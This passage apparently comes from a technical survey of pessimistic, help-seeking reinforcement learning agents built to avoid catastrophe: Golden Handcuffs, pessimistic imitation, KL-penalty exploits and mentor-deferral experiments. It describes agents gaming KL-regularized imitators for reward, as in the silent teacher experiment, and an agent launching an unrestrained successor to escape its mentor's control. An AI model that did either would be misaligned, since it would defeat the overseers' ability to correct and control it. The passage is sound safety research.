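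That guarantee holds for a program that people can run, and it could keep the robot off untried ice if "sunk" were on the list of states. I therefore think Cohen and Hutter's objection is a little too strong for untried actions, though it's right about failures that nobody has listed. A fixed list of states also can't represent a world that changes in new ways, such as a road that becomes dangerous for the first time next year. The catastrophe twin covers such cases because it's a program that can depend on the whole history.

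### When more pessimism does harm

An early experiment suggests that extra pessimism can do harm, even though it preserves the safety argument. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes a method by Matthias Heger that judges each action by its worst possible outcome. This looks sensible in Heger's own example, where the method picks a policy that always earns about 310 over one that has an expected return of about 311 but might earn only 44.

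Heger's method keeps an estimate for each action and replaces it only when a new result is lower, so one very bad result permanently leaves an action with a very low estimate. Chris Gaskett tested the method in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and random movement, and found that its extreme pessimism did more harm than good. He also tried a compromise that uses a weighted average of the estimates for the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, the agent was still about as pessimistic, but it sometimes reached the goal, which it didn't do with Heger's method.

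This is weaker evidence against Cohen and Hutter's agent than it might seem. Heger's method assumes that chance events will turn out as badly as possible, whereas their agent is pessimistic only about which world-model is true and can defer when every plan looks hopeless. But an approximation that takes a new minimum at every step, over models that disagree about many things, moves towards the behavior that Gaskett saw, and may be safe without ever accomplishing anything.

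### What each substitute puts at risk

The table lists what engineers have to replace and which step of the proof stops working if the replacement is poor.

| Part of the ideal agent | Practical substitute | Step of the proof at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model class with the true environment and every twin | Neural networks of a fixed design | The twin starts with a weight above zero |
| Bayes' rule for every model | Training on past data | The true environment's weight is unlikely to fall very far |
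| The exact considered set | An ensemble, or a penalty on reward where models are uncertain | The set includes the twin whenever its weight is above 1 − β |
| The exact minimum over that set | An adversary, meaning a model trained to predict low reward while still fitting the data | A plan that causes E has a pessimistic value of 0 |
| One minimum for a whole plan | A new minimum at every step | Safety: none. Performance: the agent's plan has the highest single minimum |
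| A search through every future | A short lookahead | Safety: none. Performance: the agent accounts for nearly all future reward |
| The best plan in that search | A trained policy | The agent never picks a plan worth 0 when a better one exists |
| Deferral when every plan is worth exactly 0 | Deferral when measured uncertainty passes a threshold | The mentor takes over when every available action might cause E |
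| Deferral when a sampled mentor-model looks better | A fixed budget or schedule for asking | Performance: the agent keeps learning from the mentor while the mentor might be better |

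## Can the agent be redesigned so that less has to be approximated?

Two later designs avoid part of the exact calculation that Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent needs. Golden Handcuffs replaces the worst case with an ordinary average. Pessimistic imitation keeps a worst case but applies it to guesses about what a trusted person would do, so it needs no model of the world.

### Golden Handcuffs

In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. An agent that has only received good rewards then has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Designers could get the same effect by compressing the true rewards into the top of the range the agent expects. An L of one million corresponds to using only the top millionth of that range.

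The agent has one or more mentors, and at each step t it follows this procedure:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a shift, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the value of its best plan, averaged over all its world-models. If that value is −1 or less, a mentor takes this step.
3. With probability t^(−1/3), the agent also picks a mentor at random and hands over control for a longer shift of ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
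4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the first action of its best plan.

Suppose the delivery robot's model C, in which the ice breaks, now predicts a reward of −L forever. The ice is then worth 0.873 − 0.01L. At L = 100 this is −0.127, so the robot takes the road, which is worth 0.60, and does not need its mentor. But if snow closed the road and left only the ice, the robot would drive onto it, because −0.127 is still above −1. The robot leaves that decision to its mentor only if L is at least 187.3.

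### Stopping complexity

To prove that the agent is safe, Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of how novel a moment is. They use stopping complexity, a concept from earlier work in computer science. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one bit at a time, and halts exactly at that moment.

Most moments late in a long history take many bits to specify. A program that halts at step 7,316,204 needs about 23 bits just to encode the number. But a program that halts when the robot first drives onto ice is equally short whether that happens on the first day or after ten years.

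The agent's prior covers every world-model that a program can compute, and each extra bit of description halves a model's weight. For any world-model and any halting program, the prior therefore includes a combined model that copies the world-model until the program halts, then predicts −L forever. If the program halts when an event E first happens, the combined model is a catastrophe twin like the one in the 2020 proof. That proof relied only on the twin of the true environment, but here every world-model has a twin.

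Until E happens, no data can distinguish a model from its twin. The twins' combined share of the posterior therefore never falls below a constant times 2^(−K(E)), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E. If an action would cause E, its value is −L under the twins and at most 1 under the other models. If the twins' share is at least 2/(L + 1), the average value is −1 or less. The agent acts only when its best plan is worth more than −1, so it never chooses that action.

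This gives the safety condition L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event E. If L is that large, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. If a mentor or the outside world causes E, the agent hands over control immediately, so the mentor can shut it down.

The 2020 theorem allows a small probability of failure because misleading data can shrink the weight of the true environment and its twin. In Golden Handcuffs, any weight the true environment loses goes to models with their own twins, so the guarantee holds with certainty. That guarantee also doesn't depend on the true environment's prior weight. If that weight is 2⁻²⁰ and the twin needs 20 extra bits, the 2020 bound requires 1 − β to be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a 1 percent risk, while Golden Handcuffs needs L to be about a million times 2^C.

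### The price of a large L

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of about 10³⁰ times 2^C, and the factor 2^C is unknown.

A larger L makes the agent defer more. If true rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L at one million, γ at 0.99 and w at 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 1.4 billion steps, or 44 years at one decision per second.

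That figure is an upper bound, not a prediction. The agent defers only if it gives negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, with the near future counting most. Each time such a reward fails to appear, the models that predicted it lose weight, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that these probabilities can add up to at most ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) over the agent's lifetime, which is 1,386 here. The bound of 1.4 billion assumes that every deferral adds only the minimum of one millionth to this total.

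There is also a lower limit. A program that halts at step 5,000 takes about 20 bits, so an L large enough for 20-bit events also makes the agent defer to its mentors on roughly its first 6,500 steps, which is in effect a training period.

The random shifts require far more mentor time than that. With γ at 0.99, the agent has a 1 percent chance of starting a shift at step one million, and the shift lasts about 230 steps, so the mentors are in control about 70 percent of the time. That share falls to about 26 percent at step one billion and about 4 percent at step one trillion.

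In return, the agent learns to match its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen measure its regret against how that mentor would do from the same situation. For any small ε, the number of steps among the first T with regret of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so their share of all steps approaches zero. The 2020 agent had no such rate, and its performance theorem covered only one mentor.

The constants undo much of this progress because they grow at least as fast as L². The full theorem gives an upper bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed T even without the theorem. With the numbers above and a single mentor, the bound is larger than T until about step 2 × 10⁴¹. A safe L therefore makes the performance guarantee useless on any human timescale, though the agent might do much better than its guarantee.

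### What Golden Handcuffs leaves unsolved

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable because it averages over every possible program. Designers could limit the prior to events that a program can recognize quickly, as Cohen and Hutter did, but the agent would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that engineers might adapt existing machine learning if neural networks approximate such a prior well enough.

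An approximation would have a simpler structure because it would need one predictor instead of a set of rival models. But the predictor would have to get very small probabilities right. At L = 1,000,000, safety depends on whether it gives permanent disaster a probability of two in a million or a much smaller one. A reward of −L never appears in real data, so ordinary training teaches a network to give it almost no probability. Engineers would have to make the predictor give −L enough probability in novel situations, and the proof doesn't provide a method for doing this.

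Like the 2020 agent, Golden Handcuffs blocks beneficial novelty along with the harmful kind. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that the mentors are safe.

Finally, they worry that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took over the original agent might have no power over the successor. The safety theorem offers some protection, because "the agent launches an unrestrained successor" is an event that a large enough L would prevent. But a program that recognizes such a successor in a stream of raw data could be very long, and writing and running software may be a normal part of the agent's job.

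Ebtekar and Cohen avoid the need to describe disasters by defining E as the event that the agent takes an action every mentor has zero probability of taking. If the mentors are short programs, E is simple and the agent will never take such an action. A human mentor is not a short program, so for people this rule would need an enormous L. The other redesign instead has the agent learn what the person would do.

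### Pessimism about a person

In his Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), Cohen developed the pessimistic reinforcement learner and a pessimistic imitator based on similar principles. He described both as idealized and wrote that they need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty.

The imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda underestimates the probability of each action and asks its mentor with the remaining probability. To find these underestimates, it ranks its models of the mentor by posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The underestimate for an action is the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.

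Suppose the robot has three models of what its mentor would do at the lake, and α is 0.005, low enough to keep all three.

| Mentor-model | Posterior weight | Probability of the road | Probability of the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drives on ice | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Sometimes drives on ice | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Has no preference | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| Minimum | | 0.5 | 0 |

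An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, so it drives onto the ice 2.3 percent of the time. The pessimistic imitator takes the road half the time, asks for help the other half, and never chooses the ice. If it keeps the true mentor-model, the imitator can't take any action the mentor would never take. The probability that it ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's prior weight.

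This design doesn't need world-models, rewards or planning. It works in any environment that responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. But the mentor's true policy must be in the model class, and the designers must set α well below that policy's prior weight, which they can only guess. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general guidance on estimating that weight, and that the first assumption is also unrealistic for many uses.

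The imitator was tested on a toy problem in which a travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each request calls for four yes-or-no choices, and the employee makes each at random with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are twelve such probabilities to learn, which gives 3¹² (531,441) mentor-models. A client quits if the pattern of recommendations looks clearly wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit. Three in eight steps involve a client request, so it asked for help on about 4 percent of requests.

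This is a rare case where the program that ran is the one the theorem describes, because the researchers built the problem so that the assumptions hold. It also shows how loose the theory can be. The theorem about asking bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. If all the models start with equal weight, that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, while the imitator asked a few hundred times. The figure of 1.4 billion deferrals for Golden Handcuffs may be a similar overestimate, but nobody has run that agent.

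As with the 2020 agent, the asking becomes rarer but may never stop.

### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

An imitator does only what its mentor would do, so it can't be much better than its mentor. A common compromise is to train an agent for reward but penalize it for departing from an imitator. Developers fine-tune language models this way, starting with a base policy that predicts human text and then using reinforcement learning with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the base policy. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, taken over the actions the new policy takes. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

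If the base policy were a perfect copy of a trusted person, the penalty for anything the person would never do would be infinite, so the agent would never do it either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can disappear when the base policy is a learned imitator. A revised version appeared at a conference in 2025.

In the table, the average imitator gives driving onto the ice a probability of 0.023, so the penalty for a policy that always does so is ln(1/0.023), or about 3.8 nats. If the real mentor never drives on ice, the true penalty should be infinite. The imitator's estimate still fits its data, which are too limited to rule the ice out. Its training encourages it to give a reasonable probability to everything the mentor does, but doesn't ensure that it gives zero probability to everything the mentor wouldn't do.

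The problem is worst in new situations. For every mentor-model, a Bayesian imitator with a universal prior also includes a variant in which the mentor behaves normally until an unprecedented event E, then acts to maximize the agent's reward. This variant is again a kind of catastrophe twin. A pessimistic agent would treat it as a reason to avoid E, but here it does harm, because its weight can allow an agent with a KL penalty to take the actions it predicts.

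The variant takes only slightly longer to describe than the original. The description adds a program for the reward function, a program that recognizes E, a number that sets how close to the maximum the reward should be, and some fixed overhead. If these take 20 bits in total, the agent can imitate the mentor without penalty until a suitable event occurs, then switch to near-optimal reward seeking for a one-time penalty of at most 20 bits (about 14 nats), no matter how long it continues.

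More human data barely helps, because there are always simple events that have not happened yet, such as reaching step one trillion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This result shows that little is needed to get near-maximal reward, but it doesn't show that getting it is harmful. The danger depends on a further premise, which Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work, that pushing an imperfect reward function close to its maximum usually leads to bad outcomes. It also depends on the agent being clever enough to find a policy that does this.

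Choosing another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues examined total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. With a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximize reward become more probable, even if the base policy copies the person perfectly.

### The silent teacher

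Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model that they described as nearly state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy for the teacher. A separate sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward depended on that score. They found an ordinary penalty hard to tune, so they designed a network that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation, which was 256 tokens (word fragments) long. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and left out one of the four because the agent had not learned to get much reward.

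With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned the neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and each empty turn after that used very little. With 10 nats, it could not enforce complete silence, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

A policy 10 nats from the base model could behave in a way that the base model does spontaneously in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from the base model's imitation of it. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89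 percent of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A small budget per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy is still close to its base.

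The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behavior that people wouldn't show while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't confirm the theory's more alarming claim, that reward-maximizing policies incur a small penalty because they are simple. Silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the training were too weak to produce the failure they predict. They also tested only one task.

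### Replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one

The proposed repair is to use the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. As long as the imitator keeps the true mentor-model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the real mentor would. Departing from the imitator therefore uses at least as much of the budget as departing from the mentor, so any policy within the budget relative to the imitator is also within it relative to the mentor. In the table, the minimum probability for the ice is 0, so driving onto it would require an infinite budget. Always taking the road requires ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

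If the models disagree a lot, every available action may be unacceptable. The agent must then be able to refuse to act and, ideally, to ask the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best, because the agent can't depart far from human behavior.

The guarantee is also weaker for things the mentor would do very rarely than for things the mentor would never do. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can raise the probability of an outcome from one in a billion to about one half. So designers have to keep the budget small or trust the mentor never to cause the disaster.

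Nobody has tested the repair on a language model, because computing the pessimistic imitator at that scale is an open problem. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

The table compares both redesigns with the six conditions of the 2020 proof. The last column applies to the pessimistic imitator both on its own and as a base policy.

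| Condition in the 2020 proof | Golden Handcuffs | Pessimistic imitation |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment is in the model class | Needed for performance, not for safety | Dropped, but the mentor's true policy must be among the mentor-models |
| The class contains the catastrophe twins | Needed for every world-model | Dropped |
| The agent finds the considered set exactly | Dropped, but the average must get tiny probabilities right | Needed for the set of mentor-models |
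| The agent plans exactly | Needed | Dropped, because the guarantee covers any policy within the budget |
| Real rewards stay above a fixed positive number | Relaxed: they must not be negative, and only performance depends on it | Dropped |
| The mentor is safe | Needed | Needed |

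## What happened when agents that ask for help were built, and how often must they ask?

The most direct attempt to build Cohen and Hutter's agent came from AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams try a research project. In 2021, Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke, mentored by Cohen, designed a pessimistic agent that asks for help but has no world-models.

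### Pessimism without world-models

The team started from Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. An ordinary Q-learner takes the action with the highest estimate, called its Q-value. The team's agent, DistQL, keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value and compares actions by a low quantile of that distribution. If an action's 5 percent quantile is 0.70, for example, the agent assigns at most a 5 percent chance to the true value being below 0.70.

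In the delivery robot example, the ice is worth 0.90 with probability 0.90, 0.70 with probability 0.09, and 0 with probability 0.01. The 5 percent quantile is 0.70, so a robot using it drives onto the ice. The 0.5 percent quantile is 0, so a robot using it takes the road. The 2020 agent makes the same decisions at β = 0.95 and β = 0.995 respectively. More generally, if the catastrophe twin's posterior probability is more than i, any plan whose next action causes E has an i-quantile of 0. That step of the safety proof would still work if the quantiles came from the exact posterior.

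However, DistQL only approximates its quantiles, and the evidence for its safety is an experiment in a small gridworld surrounded by cliffs, with random rewards and random movement. An agent that stepped over a cliff got zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but never off the edge. The agent eventually stopped asking for help, earned more than the mentor, and never fell.

This matches what Cohen and Hutter proved for their ideal agent, but only in one small world and with a mentor that is easy to beat because it moves at random. DistQL keeps one distribution for each state and action, so, like any agent with a fixed list of states, it can't represent a danger that depends on history unless the designers build that history into the state.

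The team planned to move on to balancing a pole on a cart, which has a continuous range of states. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewer asked Cohen for a problem he was stuck on, and he named pessimistic reinforcement learning in practice, which he called "tricky". He had been using Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown quantity along with a margin of error that usually widens farther from the data.

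### An agent that learns when to be cautious

The agent in *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) keeps something closer to a set of hypotheses. It sees an image and chooses one of eleven actions. In training, the images are handwritten digits. Ten of the actions name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh stands for asking for help and always earns 0.25. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, for which no digit is a sensible answer.

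The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward, each from a different random start. The networks make similar predictions for digits and for the help action, but their predictions may differ for naming a digit when the picture is a boot. To make the policy cautious where predictions differ, they used a method called k-of-N. In each of 100 rounds, the program draws N networks, finds the k that predict the lowest reward for the current policy, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward those k predict. Using 1-of-20 trains the policy for something near the worst case, while 10-of-10 trains it for the average.

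The researchers trained some policies to do well on a collection of new images and others to do well on a single image. The table shows how often the 1-of-20 policies asked for help.

| Images | One policy for the whole collection | A separate policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |

A policy that relied on a single network asked for help on fewer than 2 percent of the clothing images. When the most cautious policy in the right-hand column labeled a letter as a digit, the letter usually looked like a digit, as o and s do.

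The columns differ so much because one takes a single minimum over the whole collection of images, while the other takes a separate minimum for each image. Cohen and Hutter's definition of their agent differs from their algorithm in the same way. The worst network for a whole collection only has to be worst on average, so it may predict good rewards for many individual images. With a separate minimum for each image, a different network can be the worst each time. The extra caution did little harm here, since every policy still labeled between 96 and 99 percent of new digits correctly.

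In other versions of the task, the cautious choice was less obvious. In one, naming a higher digit earned more reward if correct and lost more if wrong, and the cautious policies chose lower digits for unfamiliar images. In another, asking for help was rewarded only when a signal in the input showed that help was available, and the cautious policies never asked when the signal was absent. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a driving game in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training. When obstacles appeared on the road, the cautious policies slowed down and hit fewer of them, while the others drove at nearly full speed throughout.

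The caution disappeared when the researchers added some noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 percent of the digits, or 600 images. With so little data, the networks had not learned that asking for help reliably gives a reward of 0.25, so asking looked risky too. With 10 percent of the data, the agent was more cautious than with all of it. An agent that treats asking as one more action has to learn that asking is safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because its designers write the deferral rule into the program.

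Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved a limit on how far the best policy from all the training rounds can fall short of the ideal k-of-N policy. But with eleven actions, rewards of at most 1, and 100 rounds, that limit is about 1.6 at 95 percent confidence under a standard learning rule, which is more than the difference of 1 between the best and worst possible rewards. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 27,000 rounds and, with 20 new networks in each, about 540,000 networks. The limit also applies to the best policy, but the researchers tested the one from the last round, which may not be the best.

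Even a tight limit would compare the policy only with an ideal based on the same networks. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about rewards, so it doesn't cover uncertainty about whether ice will break under a robot, for example. The researchers call the assumption strong, say that most practical uses would have to relax it, and describe their system as a proof of concept.

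### Agents that ask too late

Pictures of boots look nothing like digits, so a harder test uses a new situation that looks almost the same as the old one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often jumps over it and keeps running right, because it has learned to go right, which in training was the same as reaching the coin. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization.

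The agent could ask an expert for its next move. The expert was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules that trigger a request when the agent seems unsure which action to take, for example when its most probable action has a low probability. They compared the rules on 1,000 levels at equal rates of asking. With each rule, the agent earned more than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and no rule was clearly better than the others.

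However, the agent usually asked for help too late. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. In CoinRun the agent only misses a reward of 10, but a robot that asks for help once it is on ice may be unable to recover.

The researchers then trained an anomaly detector on scenes from the training levels, so the agent would ask for help whenever a scene looked unusual. The detector did better than the five rules, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw picture. But asking at random times did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because more of them came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

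To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which a real designer usually couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert. The controller given the raw image asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where a coin often was.

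This is probably because the agent's features don't represent the coin. In training, it could earn the full reward without detecting the coin, so it never learned to. A pessimistic agent whose models used only those features would have the same weakness at any β, because none of its models could depend on where the coin was.

That experiment covers one game, one training method and an agent that doesn't learn from the help it gets. Some of the same researchers have since built a broader benchmark, YRC-Bench, which has several kinds of environment and simulated experts (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*). The agent never interacts with an expert during training, and then has to decide when to hand over control in a changed environment. This is closer to real use, where designers can't tune the rule for asking on the situations they fear.

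*EqC* (2026) describes a physical robot that folds clothes and monitors its own behavior for signs of trouble. When its warning signal stays above a threshold, an expert takes over and finishes the task, and the robot learns from what the expert did. In one demonstration, the robot had learned from 18 examples, and the expert was an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that had practiced on the robot beforehand. The demonstration supports the claim that a machine can both notice trouble and take over. It is weak evidence about catastrophes, because a late alarm does little harm when the robot can fold the shirt again. The 2020 safety theorem also requires a safe mentor, and practice at folding doesn't establish that the expert is safe.

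### Why rare questions can be fatal

Better features and alarms would help, but any rule for asking can achieve only so much. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole series is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 situations has only a 37 percent chance of surviving them all.

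They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, an assumption they call local generalization. A mentor's action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss of safety grows in proportion to the distance between the situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help can make a fatal mistake. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, the range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and the agent has two actions. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies unpredictably between sections, so advice in one section doesn't help the agent in any other.

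If the agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 times, it never asks about at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly survive.

Plaut and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of situations, the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's approaches 1 in the worst case. In the conference version, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) conclude that, without further assumptions, an agent must keep asking about some fixed share of situations forever, or in the worst case it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

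This seems to contradict Cohen and Hutter, whose agent asks with a probability that approaches zero and is still probably safe. The results differ because Plaut and colleagues fix the rule for asking and then look for the worst possible world, whereas Cohen and Hutter fix the world and then choose a high enough β. A model of the world described above has to record the safe action in each of 10,000 sections. If each bit halves its prior weight, the model starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the 2020 bound guarantees nothing unless 1 − β is smaller than that. An agent with such a β would presumably ask for a very long time.

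### When an agent can stop asking

The worst case depends on a mentor whose behavior has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues show that if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, an agent can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as its mentor. For example, if the mentor drives onto the ice only when it is thicker than some fixed amount, the agent needs to learn only that thickness.

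The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. Rules with a single threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because given two thicknesses of ice, no such rule would drive on the thinner and refuse the thicker. The VC dimension must be finite, and the situations must not cluster too heavily around a few points. If an adversary picks the situations instead, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, must be finite.

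Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks for help on two kinds of occasion:

- At random, with a fixed probability, so that it keeps collecting answers.
- Whenever the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that it is too far from every earlier question to which the mentor answered with the action the agent now wants to take.

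Asking the mentor at random times limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor has already approved the same action in a similar situation. The agent never needs to observe an action's probability of causing disaster, which would be impossible.

The rate of asking falls very slowly if each situation has many features. A later paper by Plaut and colleagues, on irreversible dynamics, gives an improved limit on the share of situations that lead to a question. This limit shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of situations and n is the number of features that describe each one. The table leaves out constant factors.

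| Number of features | Share of questions after a million situations | Situations needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

These are upper limits from a proof, and a real agent might ask for help much less often. But the limit on the agent's extra risk shrinks almost as slowly, so a designer who relies on the proof has to accept a huge number of questions and a long wait for safety.

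The algorithm can also be too slow to run. The 2024 version works through a list of candidate rules at every step. With one feature and a million situations, the list may need up to 410,000 rules if the VC dimension is 1, and up to about 10⁵⁶ if it is 10. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because it is intractable in complicated environments, but their own method is practical only for simple classes of rules.

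### Irreversible mistakes and the trouble with similarity

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing. The later paper, published in a journal in 2026, also covers reward in Markov decision processes where some changes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall against its mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. The number of states can be infinite, so the agent may never see the same one twice.

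The result follows from a proof that if an algorithm avoids catastrophe in the paper's general sense, the same algorithm, without modification, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never observes how dangerous its actions are, so its behavior can't depend on which measure of danger applies. This means a single run meets the safety limit for every allowed measure at once, including measures based on how likely an action is to lead to particular states.

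The shortfall is measured against a mentor that starts from the same point as the agent, so a robot that sinks in the lake on the first day counts as a failure because it falls behind a mentor that stayed on the road. The 2020 performance theorem instead compares the robot with a mentor that has to continue from the bottom of the lake. Plaut and colleagues think theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without being reset. However, their agent only learns to match its mentor, while the pessimistic agent has a chance of doing much better.

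These results assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class and that the agent can tell which situations are similar, instead of assuming that the true environment is in the model class. The agent doesn't need a full description of what makes situations similar, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest one it has already asked about. Plaut and colleagues call this "far from trivial" but argue that it is easier than constructing the full description.

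CoinRun shows how this can fail. A level with the coin in the middle looks just like one with the coin at the end to an agent whose features leave out the coin, so the distance between them is close to zero. The right moves differ, which violates local generalization for those features. The agent would treat the new level as familiar and act on advice that no longer applies. According to Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even when the mentor's rule is simple.

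### Does enough pessimism mean asking forever?

Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen and Hutter's agent, wrote that if β is high enough for people to be confident the agent is safe, it may end up always deferring to the mentor, which would make it useless. He took the point from Cohen's own post.

The objection is wrong if taken literally, because the 2020 performance theorem holds for every β below 1, so the probability of deferral approaches zero. *Safety cases for Pessimism* relies on this theorem to argue that pessimism is compatible with competent pursuit of a goal. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it can take extremely long.

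Suppose that, for each day n, the delivery robot has a model with weight 0.0001/n² in which every route collapses that morning. As long as that weight is above 1 − β, the robot considers the model and defers on day n. If 1 − β is 10⁻⁸, the robot defers every day for about 100 days. If 1 − β is 8 × 10⁻³³, the value needed earlier for an event that takes 100 bits to describe, it defers every day for about 300 billion years.

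Cohen replies that more training data will help, and for ordinary worries it does. If the robot predicts that a particular bridge is unsafe, the mentor can drive across it a few times. But driving across it today doesn't help if the prediction is that the bridge will collapse tomorrow.

He also suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions. The robot could make ordinary predictions about traffic and customers and assume the worst only about whether someone gets hurt. That would remove many reasons to defer, and "does someone get hurt?" is much easier to write down than a list of all the ways it could happen. But the designers would again have to decide in advance which kinds of harm matter, and pessimism was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. The restriction also wouldn't remove far-fetched models that predict injuries, such as one in which every route collapses tomorrow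 and hurts people.

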